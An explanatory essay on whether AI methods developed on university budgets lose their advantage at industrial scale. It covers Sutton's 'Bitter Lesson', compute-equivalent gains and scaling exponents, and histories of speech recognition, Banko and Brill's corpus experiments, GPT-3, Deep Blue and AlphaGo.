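# Whether academic AI methods lose their advantage at industrial scale

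## The claim, and how a method's advantage can change with scale

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through examples. University groups mostly experiment on a few chips and publish what they find, while a handful of companies train the largest models on clusters of many thousands of chips. A typical paper proposes a new method, such as a different network design or a better way to select data, and reports that it beats a baseline, the standard method it is compared against, under the same budget. The method's advantage is the margin by which it beats the baseline.

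Researchers often say that academic AI methods lose their advantage at industrial scale. A new method beats a simpler one in a small experiment, but stops winning when a company gives the simpler method far more data and computing power. In the weak form of this claim, the advantage shrinks. A method that halves the cost of a small experiment might save five percent on a large one, too little to justify the engineering time needed to rewrite a company's software. In the strong form, the simpler method beats the new one once both get enough computing power, so a company that adopts the new method pays more for a worse model.

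In this debate, an academic method is one that its inventors first developed and tested on the budget of a university group, even if they worked elsewhere. Industrial scale means training with amounts of data and computing power that few besides large companies can afford.

### Sutton's argument

The best-known argument behind the claim is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet researchers plan each project as if their computing power were constant. Under that assumption, one of the few ways to do better is to build in what people already know about the problem, such as the rules of grammar, the shape of the vocal tract, or the principles of good chess. This works at first, and researchers enjoy it. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computation becomes available,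 and the built-in knowledge begins to hinder progress.

Sutton gives several reasons for that last step. Researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time to work on using more computation. They also grow attached to the approach they have invested in. And knowledge tends to complicate a method, making it less suited to search and learning, the two techniques he thinks can use any amount of computation. Search means trying very many possibilities, and learning means setting a system's numbers from data. He supports the pattern with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concludes that researchers should build in only the methods a system needs to make discoveries itself.

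Sutton contrasts human knowledge with computation, and a method's place in that contrast is little guide to who invented it or on what budget. A university group can invent a general learning procedure that improves with scale, and a company can fill its systems with expertise. Michael Nielsen pointed out in a reply to the essay that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of them drawn from expert analysis. Many academic methods, such as a new rule for updating a network's numbers, contain no knowledge of the problem. Sutton's thesis doesn't cover these methods, which may still lose their advantage at scale for some other reason. One can therefore accept the bitter lesson and reject the claim about academic methods, or the reverse.

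Nielsen's main complaint was that Sutton says general methods "ultimately" win, which could mean in five years or a hundred. That doesn't help a researcher choose a method for the next five. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, published a week after Sutton's essay, objected that human design always remains but moves to other parts of the work, since people still choose the network's structure, assemble the data and write the labels. An assumption that people build into a method, instead of letting the method learn it from data, is called an inductive bias. A famous example is the assumption, built into the most successful image networks of the time, that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks also saw a connection between Sutton's argument and the difference between universities and companies. If success depends on computation, those who can buy it have the advantage,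 and he thought the cost was already moving beyond "even large university departments".

### What a training run consists of

Comparing academic and industrial scale requires a few terms. A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and training is the process that sets them. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model receives a batch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next tokens, computes an error called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training; later stages turn the result into a usable assistant.

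Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Each parameter takes about two operations per token to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with one billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2×10^20 FLOP to train.

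Researchers must choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before a training run starts. These include the learning rate (which determines how far each step shifts the parameters), the batch size, and the number of layers. Nobody knows the best values in advance, they change as the model grows, and finding them takes many trial runs.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error as a function of its size, its data or its training compute. In terms of compute, the common form is

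loss = E + a·C^(−b)

E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she opened the", several words are possible, so even a perfect model would sometimes guess wrong. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the excess error, which more compute can reduce. The scaling exponent b determines how fast the excess error falls, and it is small. With b = 0.10, ten times as much compute lowers the excess error by about 21 percent, and halving it takes 1,024 times as much.

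### Budgets in 2026

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, lists xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Companies rarely publish this figure, so larger runs probably exist. In *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong put the largest pretraining runs of 2026 at about 1.3×10^27 FLOP, but this is an outsider's guess. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

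University budgets are easier to observe. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the parallel chips on which nearly everyone trains neural networks) at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for renting more in the cloud. Published papers give a similar figure. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) collected hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among the papers that gave enough detail, the median configuration in 2025 had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations a second, exactly that of four Nvidia A100 GPUs. Only 11.7 percent of the papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. The sample includes company papers, which reported more hardware, so the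 median for universities alone is probably lower.

Four A100s running at peak speed for a month would perform about 3×10^21 operations. Grok 4's training run would take them about 12,700 years. The real gap is larger, because training does not reach a chip's peak speed and a paper needs dozens of runs. The gap has also been growing. The median hardware in Chen and colleagues' sample became about 14 times faster between 2020 and 2025, while growth of fivefold a year multiplies the compute of the largest models by about 3,000 over five years.

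The best-equipped universities have far more computing power than most, but still far less than the leading AI companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), Harvard's Kempner Institute runs 1,144 GPUs, one of the strongest clusters in academia. Its standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip, an account using 96 of the institute's H100s for a month could perform about 2.5×10^23 operations, roughly 1/2,000 of the number used to train Grok 4.

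### The compute-equivalent gain

Comparing methods at such different scales requires a measure of advantage that means the same thing at every scale. The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the baseline needs to match the new method. A gain of 2 means that the new method reaches the same error with half the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats this gain as a function of compute instead of a single number, so the claim about academic methods can be stated exactly.

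Suppose that the baseline's excess error after C operations is a·C^(−b), and that the new method's is a'·C^(−b'). Give the baseline a budget C. The new method reaches the same error with some other budget C', which satisfies

a'·C'^(−b') = a·C^(−b)

Solving for C' gives C' = (a'/a)^(1/b')·C^(b/b'). The gain is C divided by C':

gain = (a/a')^(1/b')·C^(1−b/b')

The first factor does not depend on the budget, so the gain changes with scale only through the exponent 1−b/b'. If the two methods have the same scaling exponent, 1−b/b' is zero and the gain is scale-invariant, the same at every budget. The gain grows with compute if b' is larger than b and shrinks if b' is smaller. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a method with a twofold gain at 10^15 FLOP, which may still have a twofold gain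 at 10^25 or may by then have a thousandfold one. If researchers knew beforehand that the gain was scale-invariant, one test at one size would be enough. Since they do not, they have to test at several sizes.

A very small difference in the exponent is enough to erase a method's advantage. If a baseline has b = 0.10, and a new method has b' = 0.09 and a twofold gain at the size of a university experiment, the exponent in the formula is 1 − 0.10/0.09, or −1/9. The gain falls to 1, which is no advantage, when the baseline's budget has grown by a factor of 2^9 = 512. At 10,000 times the original budget, the gain is about 0.72, so the new method needs about 1.4 times the baseline's compute. The table shows how the same twofold gain changes with scale for methods with exponents smaller than, equal to and larger than the baseline's 0.10.

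| Baseline's budget, relative to the first experiment | Gain if b' = 0.09 | Gain if b' = 0.10 | Gain if b' = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 3.04 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 2.00 | 4.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 2.00 | 5.70 |

These exponents are realistic, since Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for a modern version of the Transformer, the network design used in nearly all large language models. Training Grok 4 took roughly 100,000 times as much compute as four A100s provide in a month.

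If the formula holds at every size, a gain that shrinks at all must eventually drop below 1, so the weak form of the claim becomes the strong form at some budget. Nielsen's complaint about "ultimately" applies to the separate question of whether anyone can pay for that budget.

Data filtering is a current example of a method whose advantage changes with scale. Companies and universities both pretrain on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and usually discard most of it as junk. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the Stanford researchers Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto could not afford to train on the whole archive, so they scaled down both the data and the models. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text. They then trained models of several sizes on each version and on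 the raw sample, repeating the text many times. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the raw sample looked as if it would never catch up with four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five after enough training. As compute increased, the raw sample went from the worst of the six datasets to the best.

The mechanism is plausible. A small model has little capacity and wastes it on junk. A large model that trains for long enough learns what it can from a small clean text, then gains from whatever signal remains in the dirty one. Mohri and colleagues connect the result with Sutton's argument because people design the filters by hand. But they also extrapolated the point at which unfiltered text would overtake filtered text for a real Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens. They put it at about 10^30 FLOP at the earliest,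 some 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute. The ranking flips in their experiments, but by their own estimate companies with that collection should keep filtering for now.

The formula assumes that both methods follow a clean power law at every scale, but a gain can change with scale even when the exponents are equal. Gundlach and colleagues work through one such case, the division of a budget between parameters and data. Researchers at OpenAI recommended one division in 2020, and researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022, in work known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. In theory, the gap in efficiency between the two recipes narrows as compute grows, then widens. Later studies traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of the models in the experiments, so a company can also be misled by its own small runs. If the baseline's error stops falling above the level that the new method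 reaches, no amount of compute lets the baseline catch up, and the gain is undefined.

### Four ways an advantage disappears

A company engineer who tries a published method and finds no benefit has learned only that it did not work there. The original baseline may have been under-tuned. The gain may have depended on the software and settings in which it was measured. The method may have a worse scaling exponent than the baseline. Or it may cost too much, or fail, on a large cluster. Only the last two explanations involve scale, and people who repeat the claim about academic methods seldom say which of the four they mean.

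If the baseline was under-tuned, the advantage never existed. Researchers have much more reason to search for good hyperparameters for their own method than for its competitor, and the effect can be large. When Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with the LSTM, an older network design that processes text one token at a time, they started from a published LSTM recipe that included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The test model's loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. Had they kept dropout, part of the Transformer's measured advantage would have come from a bad setting for the LSTM. Fair tuning takes a lot of compute, though. For each design they ran 88 short trials before the main experiment, testing 8 learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, and they tuned only the learning rate this way. They concede that undiscovered better settings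 could still narrow the gaps they report.

A gain can also be real in one codebase and vanish in another at the same scale, because methods overlap in what they fix. Gundlach and colleagues measured what each of several later refinements contributed to a modern Transformer by removing them one at a time (an ablation). Multiplying the separate results together implied that the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as a version close to the original, but the measured figure was 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may well perform worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap exaggerates what the modern engine alone is worth. A company whose system already includes most known refinements should expect less from the next one than its inventors measured on a plainer system.

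Some improvements do not overlap, however. In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026), Patel and Han trained seven generations of model recipes on seven generations of public text collections and scored every combination on a set of fairly easy tests. The sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in the scores. A better recipe seems to keep most of its value when the data change, at least at the small sizes they used.

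The strong form of the claim describes methods with a worse exponent than the baseline's, and small experiments are badly suited to detecting this. In the example with exponents of 0.10 and 0.09, the new method starts with an excess error about 6 percent below the baseline's. After a hundredfold increase in compute, a wide range for a university group, it is still ahead by 1.6 percent. Ordinary variation between runs can hide this decline, and researchers could truthfully report that their method won at every size they tried. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility of methods that do worse than the baseline at small sizes but would overtake it at large ones. With b' = 0.11, a method that needs twice the baseline's compute to reach the same error in a small experiment draws level at about 2,000 times that experiment's budget, and a group that can run only the small experiment will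 drop it.

The formula counts operations, but companies pay for time on chips, so it leaves out cost and instability on large clusters. Suppose a method has a gain of 1.3 but performs only 70 percent as many operations per second as the baseline, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Its net gain is then 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so it costs more than the baseline. On four chips, the waiting may be barely noticeable.

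Some methods stop working at larger scale. Patel and Han list problems that tend to appear as models, runs and clusters grow, such as computed corrections to the parameters that explode or shrink to nothing, shortages of memory and bandwidth, and training that is too slow to finish. Gundlach and colleagues had a milder problem on eight GPUs. Stochastic gradient descent, a simple rule for updating parameters, came within a factor of 1.67 of the standard modern rule with batches of 64 pieces of text, but they found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with batches of more than 128. Large clusters split big batches among their chips, so a rule that works only with small batches is of little use there, however well it does in a laboratory. By the same reasoning, small experiments understate the value of methods whose main benefit is stability. Patel and Han suspect that much of the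 work on model design since 2019 was of this kind and mainly made larger amounts of compute usable.

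## Speech recognition and language processing, 1971 to 2020

In 1971 the US defence department's research agency (then ARPA, now DARPA) began paying universities and companies to build programs that could understand spoken sentences. Sutton cites the resulting contest as evidence for the bitter lesson. He says that entrants using statistics and far more computation beat those relying on human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. This is a fair summary of the following thirty years, but not of the contest itself.

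### Harpy against Hearsay-II

Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted a system that knew 10,000 words and understood anyone. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), his advisers asked for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject, and Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years. The system had to understand more than 90 percent of sentences correctly, using about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

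Carnegie Mellon University entered two systems. The first, Hearsay-II, consisted of independent programs called knowledge sources (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*). One proposed syllables from the sound, another proposed words, and others checked the grammar or predicted missing words. The programs wrote their guesses, each with a rating, on a shared data structure called the blackboard. Rival guesses might be that the speaker said "tell" or "till" at a certain moment. A scheduler then picked the most promising guess to extend. Each step took a lot of computing, so Hearsay-II had to discard most possibilities early.

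Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre built for his doctorate, used the same grammar and the same first analysis of the sound, but combined its knowledge in advance. A compiler turned the grammar into a network of words, replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations, and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For a vocabulary of 1,011 words, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to build. Every path through it was a permitted sentence. To recognise a recording, Harpy worked from left to right and kept only the partial paths whose scores came close to the best so far. With this technique, called beam search, it typically had to match only about 3 percent of the nodes.

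The final tests in 1976 gave these results:

| System | Builder | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 9%, or 26% with a less restrictive grammar | 85 |
| HWIM | Bolt, Beranek and Newman | 56% | 500 |
| SDC system | System Development Corporation | 76% | 92 |

Only the two Carnegie Mellon systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II, ran on the same task and test sentences. Harpy won with as much hand-written knowledge as Hearsay-II and a third of the computation. Sutton is right that search mattered, though. Erman and colleagues think Harpy won partly because it was efficient enough to keep considering partial sentences that Hearsay-II had to abandon.

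Their other two reasons are unrelated to search. Hearsay-II had weaker rules for the junctions between words, which they call an accident of the systems' histories. Harpy had also been debugged and tuned much more, partly because each test run took little computing. Some of Harpy's advantage therefore came from being compared with an under-tuned system. The tests were also very small. At the end of 1976 Hearsay-II's score rested on 23 sentences from one speaker, so an error rate of 9 percent means two sentences. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, reports a 16 percent error rate for Hearsay-II on about 100 other sentences.

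The agency had not settled how to run the tests when the programme began. Some of its managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency dropped a planned second phase. When it returned to speech research in 1984, it agreed the tests with the researchers beforehand and ran them every year. The National Research Council credits these tests with quickly spreading the best techniques to every participant, though critics thought they also narrowed the range of ideas.

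### From phonetic rules to counted probabilities

The statistical method in Sutton's account came from a third Carnegie Mellon system, Dragon, which the graduate student James Baker demonstrated in 1974. Dragon made errors in 51 percent of sentences, against 69 percent for Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, but ran 5 to 10 times slower. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, started from a systematic comparison of the two systems. Harpy used a single network, as Dragon did, but without the probabilities.

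IBM kept the probabilities. Frederick Jelinek, who led its speech group, recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that the company took up speech because it feared that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing need, and speech would use up a lot of computing. His group asked which string of words W is most probable given the sound A. By Bayes' rule, that is the string with the largest value of

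P(A | W) · P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone who says W produces the sound A, and the second is the probability that anyone says W at all.

A hidden Markov model computes the first factor. The program cuts the recording into slices of a hundredth of a second and replaces each slice with the nearest of 200 standard sound labels. It represents a word as a chain of states, with roughly one group for each speech sound. At each slice the model is in one state, produces a label with a certain probability, and then either stays in that state or moves on. The states are called hidden because the program has only the labels.

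A phonetician might write a rule that many Americans pronounce the "t" in "water" almost like a "d". In a Markov model, the state for that "t" might instead produce a d-like label with probability 0.7 and a t-like one with probability 0.3. The model also needs no rule for slow speakers, because it can stay in a state for longer.

The probabilities come from counting. If someone had marked which state produced each slice of a large set of recordings, each probability would be a fraction, such as the share of slices from that "t" with a d-like label. Nobody has marked them, so the program begins with rough values. It calculates how likely each state is at each slice of a recording whose words it knows, adds up these likelihoods as if they were counts, and divides to get new values. It repeats this until the values settle.

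IBM estimated the second factor, P(W), even more crudely, by counting triples of words in a large body of text. If "in the" occurs 10,000 times and "in the morning" 150 times, the probability of "morning" after "in the" is 0.015. A triple that never occurs in the text would get a probability of zero, and the system could never recognise it. To avoid this, the group combined the triple's frequency with the frequencies of the word pair and the single word. Jelinek's colleagues were sure that a proper grammar would do better, and paid for a large collection of hand-parsed sentences to build one. Adding parts of speech to the word predictions did not help. Some more elaborate models helped, but not enough to justify the added complexity, and Jelinek adds that enormous amounts of online text have since weakened the case for them further. The group began applying the method to translation in 1987.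 In March 1988 an anonymous conference reviewer rejected the paper reporting its first results, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science".

The winning methods were largely academic in origin. Baker was a student, although the trade magazine Speech Technology traces his mathematics to the Institute for Defense Analyses. The IBM group developed the same approach independently. Beam search came from Lowerre's thesis and remained the most widely used search technique for decades. Carnegie Mellon also built Sphinx, which in 1987 was the first system to recognise continuous speech from a large vocabulary without training on each speaker. Its developers achieved this mainly by using recordings of many more people.

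Dragon's approach had been more accurate than Hearsay-I from the start, and it later became practical mainly because computers grew more powerful. After Baker and his wife Janet moved to IBM, their program for a 1,000-word vocabulary needed about an hour of mainframe time to decode one sentence. In 1997 their own company sold a dictation program with 23,000 words that ran on a desktop computer.

The next step fits Sutton's thesis better. For decades, engineers improved speech systems by reshaping the sound before a statistical model saw it, often in imitation of human hearing, even though this discarded information. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, by Huang, Baker and Reddy, describes how researchers using deep neural networks, which have many layers, went back to less processed versions of the sound and let the network find useful features in them. *Deep Neural Networks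 for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported the shared results of four research groups, including the University of Toronto and Microsoft. The networks beat the older statistical models on a variety of tests, sometimes by a large margin. At first they replaced only the part of the old Markov framework that scored each slice of sound, but later systems dropped the framework too. OpenAI's Whisper (2022), which learned from 680,000 hours of audio, is a single network that turns sound into text.

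### Banko and Brill's billion words

The systems in the speech contest differed in too many ways for it to isolate the effect of scale. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, ran a more controlled experiment at Microsoft Research. They gave four learning algorithms the same text and increased the amount a thousandfold.

The task was to work out which of a set of commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle", had been deleted from a sentence. Most language tasks need people to label the training examples by hand, but here any well-edited text contains the right answers. Researchers had nonetheless trained on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested on a million words of the Wall Street Journal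 that they had kept out of the training text. They averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words.

Three of the algorithms used the words near the gap, along with short phrases and parts of speech. The perceptron and winnow give each of these clues a weight and adjust the weights after a mistake, the perceptron by adding and winnow by multiplying. Naive Bayes counts how often each clue appears with each candidate word and combines the probabilities as if the clues were independent. The fourth algorithm, a memory-based learner, used only the words immediately before and after the gap. It picked the candidate it had seen most often between those two words, and if it had never seen the pair, it used only one neighbour.

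All four algorithms improved steadily up to a billion words, gaining roughly the same accuracy with every tenfold increase in text. The ranking also changed. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill that tested a slightly different set of five algorithms, reports that the memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The algorithm that did worst at a million words improved a great deal with more text.

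The simplest method fell to last place, although people often cite this work as proof that simple methods win at scale. This is probably because it relied on two neighbouring words, which contain limited information, while the other algorithms had more clues whose value they could learn from extra text. The ranking at a million words was therefore a poor guide to the ranking at a billion. The differences between algorithms also mattered less than the amount of text. The worst algorithm with about 20 million words beat the best with one million. Banko and Brill did not tune any of the five algorithms. Careful tuning might have changed their order, but it is unlikely to have erased the effect of twenty times as much data.

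The same experiments tested voting, then a popular way to improve accuracy, in which several algorithms each score the candidates and the highest combined score wins. Voting helped with very small training sets, added little beyond a million words, and lowered accuracy on the largest sets. It works when the algorithms make different mistakes, and their mistakes overlapped more as the training data grew. With a million words, one of a pair of algorithms was right in 26 percent of the cases where the other was wrong, compared with 16 percent with a billion words.

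Another popular idea, training on text that the algorithms had labelled themselves, also stopped helping as the amount of text grew. Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, used them to label the rest of the corpus, and kept only the examples on which all ten agreed. For "then" and "than", accuracy was 96.2 percent with the original million words. It rose to 97.2 percent with self-labelled examples from 100 million more, but fell to 95.9 percent with 500 million. Training on a billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8 percent.

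Active learning, in which a program chooses the examples for people to label, did better. The program chose half of the examples at random and half from those on which ten classifiers disagreed most. With the same number of labelled examples, accuracy rose as the pool of unlabelled text grew from 5 million to 100 million words. A clever method can therefore benefit from scale if it uses the extra data to choose what to learn from.

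More text would not have fixed all of winnow's errors. In a sample of the errors it still made after training on a billion words, Banko and Brill attributed 57 percent to informative words it had never seen in training, which more text could fix, and 42 percent to clues too shallow to settle the answer. Labelled text also usually costs money. Banko and Brill estimated that tagging a billion words by hand with their parts of speech would have cost about $15 million, although better tools might have cut that sharply. One of the five algorithms could not run on more than 100 million words.

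In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, writing at Google, generalized from this sort of result, arguing that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They contrasted physics, where short formulas explain a great deal, with language, where an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They advised researchers to stop looking for elegant theories of subjects like language and build models from the text that people produce anyway. In their view, speech recognition and translation had advanced furthest because people already transcribe and translate for their own purposes.

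That comparison gives the two sides different amounts of data, so it cannot show whether an elaborate method keeps its advantage when both have the same amount. It is advice about where to spend effort. Others expected a return to theory. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2007), Kenneth Church described a swing every couple of decades between learning from data and building on theory, and asked whether theory would return in the 2010s. Instead, researchers in that decade adopted neural networks trained on far more data.

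### GPT-3 and the specialised systems

In 2020 OpenAI tested how well a general model could perform without training for any particular task. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next token, on about 300 billion tokens of text, which took about 3×10^23 FLOP by the usual approximation. For each test, the researchers gave the model a few solved examples followed by the question and let it continue the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports its scores alongside those of the best systems trained on the tasks themselves.

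| Test | GPT-3 with a few examples | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Natural Questions (questions typed into Google) | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| SuperGLUE (a set of reading and reasoning tasks) | 71.8 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 narrowly beat the specialised systems on trivia but did much worse than they did on the other two tests. The comparison is weak evidence about academic methods, because the specialised systems were also large neural networks that companies had pretrained on large amounts of text. The best specialised system on both question tests came from Facebook and two universities, and it looked up passages of Wikipedia before answering.

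General models soon improved, and in 2022 Google's PaLM scored 81.4 percent on TriviaQA and 39.6 percent on Natural Questions, again with only a few examples. People now use one general model to translate, summarise and answer questions, whereas companies maintained separate systems for these jobs in 2020. Today's general models still use some of the specialists' ideas, such as looking up documents to find facts. Some academic researchers can also now do computation on what was an industrial scale in 2020. An account with 96 chips at Harvard's Kempner Institute would need a little over five weeks at peak speed to perform as many operations as GPT-3's training run.

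### Human knowledge in the training text

Sutton is not sure that GPT-3 and its successors are the bitter lesson's greatest success, though they look like it. In a podcast interview on 26 September 2025, he said that large language models use massive computation, "but they're also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether they would run out of text and give way to systems that learn from their own experience.

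Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, develops the doubt into an argument. Sutton's essay warns researchers against building their own knowledge into a system, but leaves open what happens when other people's knowledge enters through the training data. Rogers thinks language models depend on that knowledge. Chess and Go, Sutton's first examples, are misleading here because a program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to study, and get equally reliable information from all of them. Text has to be written by someone before a model can learn from it, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. On this view, scaling up language models has made AI more dependent on knowledge produced by people and given researchers less control over that knowledge.

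Rogers argues that model-written text doesn't solve the problem, because the model that writes it learned from people. Such text can teach the form of a summary but not new facts to put in one. She compares the common practice of choosing training text by its effect on selected tests to the old habit of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that researchers now supply hundreds of examples of each pattern. The examples cover common patterns well, but nobody knows which rare ones are missing. She concludes that progress in language processing needs better human contributions as well as better models, and that researchers should find ways to credit and reward the people who contribute.

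One reply is that if human data disqualifies language models, it also disqualifies two of Sutton's four examples of the bitter lesson. Speech recognition learns from human recordings and transcripts, and image networks learn from pictures that people took and labelled. Sutton even counts the "huge training sets" used in speech recognition in favour of the lesson. On this reading, his essay is about how a system gets its knowledge, and a model that extracts grammar from text by itself is doing what he recommends. However, he ends the essay by asking for systems that can discover as people do, instead of containing what people have already discovered. Language models that only imitate text do not fit that description well, and Sutton's own doubts in 2025 are consistent with this.

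The source of the knowledge matters less for the narrower question of whether a method keeps its advantage, because the new method and the baseline can use the same text. It does matter when the new method is a way of choosing text. Mohri and colleagues, for example, use filters that apply human judgement to data, and they estimate that these filters should still help at today's budgets. Rogers limits her claim to subjects in which human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn, and contrasts them with the physical world and abstract logic.

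## Chess, Go, Dota 2 and mathematical reasoning

Rogers's objection about human text hardly applies to games, or to mathematics problems whose answers a few lines of code can check, so these subjects should suit Sutton's thesis better than almost any other.

### Deep Blue

A chess program cannot examine every possible game, so it looks a limited number of moves ahead and uses an evaluation function to score the positions where it stops. This function might count the pieces on each side. The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that each player picks their best move.

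Alpha-beta search gives the same result as searching every position, with much less work. Suppose the program has found that move A keeps the game level, then finds a reply to move B that wins a knight for the opponent. It can drop B without looking at the other replies, because B is already worse than A. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 half-moves ahead involves 35^12, or about 3×10^18, positions. If the program tries the best moves first, alpha-beta search reduces this to roughly 2×35^6, or 4 billion.

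IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, began as a student project. In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a chip that generated legal chess moves. He and his fellow students built it into ChipTest, which searched about 50,000 positions a second. Their next machine, Deep Thought, reached about 700,000 and in 1988 became the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. IBM then hired part of the team. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the 1997 machine had 480 custom chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Kasparov. A three-minute search at that speed covered about 23 billion positions and looked about 12 half-moves ahead along every line. Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5, using the students' approach at about 2,500 times the speed of ChipTest.

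Sutton treats Deep Blue's win over Kasparov as a victory of massive search over attempts to encode how people understand chess, but its builders describe improving its chess knowledge as well as its search. The 1996 version searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost to Kasparov 4–2. IBM more than doubled the number of chips before the rematch. But Campbell and colleagues had decided that the search was good enough, and they spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Many of the new features fixed mistakes seen in the 1996 games or in practice against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team also gave up about two half-moves of uniform depth so that the machine could follow forcing sequences much further, as strong players do. Because speed and chess knowledge both increased between the matches, the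 two results cannot show which mattered more.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The same approach worked poorly in Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and nobody could write a good evaluation function, because whether a group of stones is safe can depend on a fight many moves away. Programs of the 1990s relied on hand-written patterns and rules, and ordinary club players could beat them.

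The first big improvement came in 2006, when Rémi Coulom at the University of Lille introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no evaluation function. The program walks down a tree of possible moves, favouring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position, plays random moves to the end of the game, and records the result at every position along the path. After many thousands of rounds, it plays the move it has tried most. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs with the help of hand-made patterns that made the random moves more sensible.

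Google's DeepMind added neural networks in its program AlphaGo. One network learned from 30 million positions in human games to predict the next move, then improved by playing against itself. A second learned to estimate who would win. AlphaGo still contained a lot of human knowledge. Its input included calculated facts such as whether a chase across the board would capture a group, and its fast simulated games relied on tens of thousands of small patterns. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

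AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and almost no hand-made features. Its single network received only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. It started from random play and trained on games against itself, using tree search to choose the moves. The network learned to predict the search's choices and the winner, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It used 4 of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for the earlier version.

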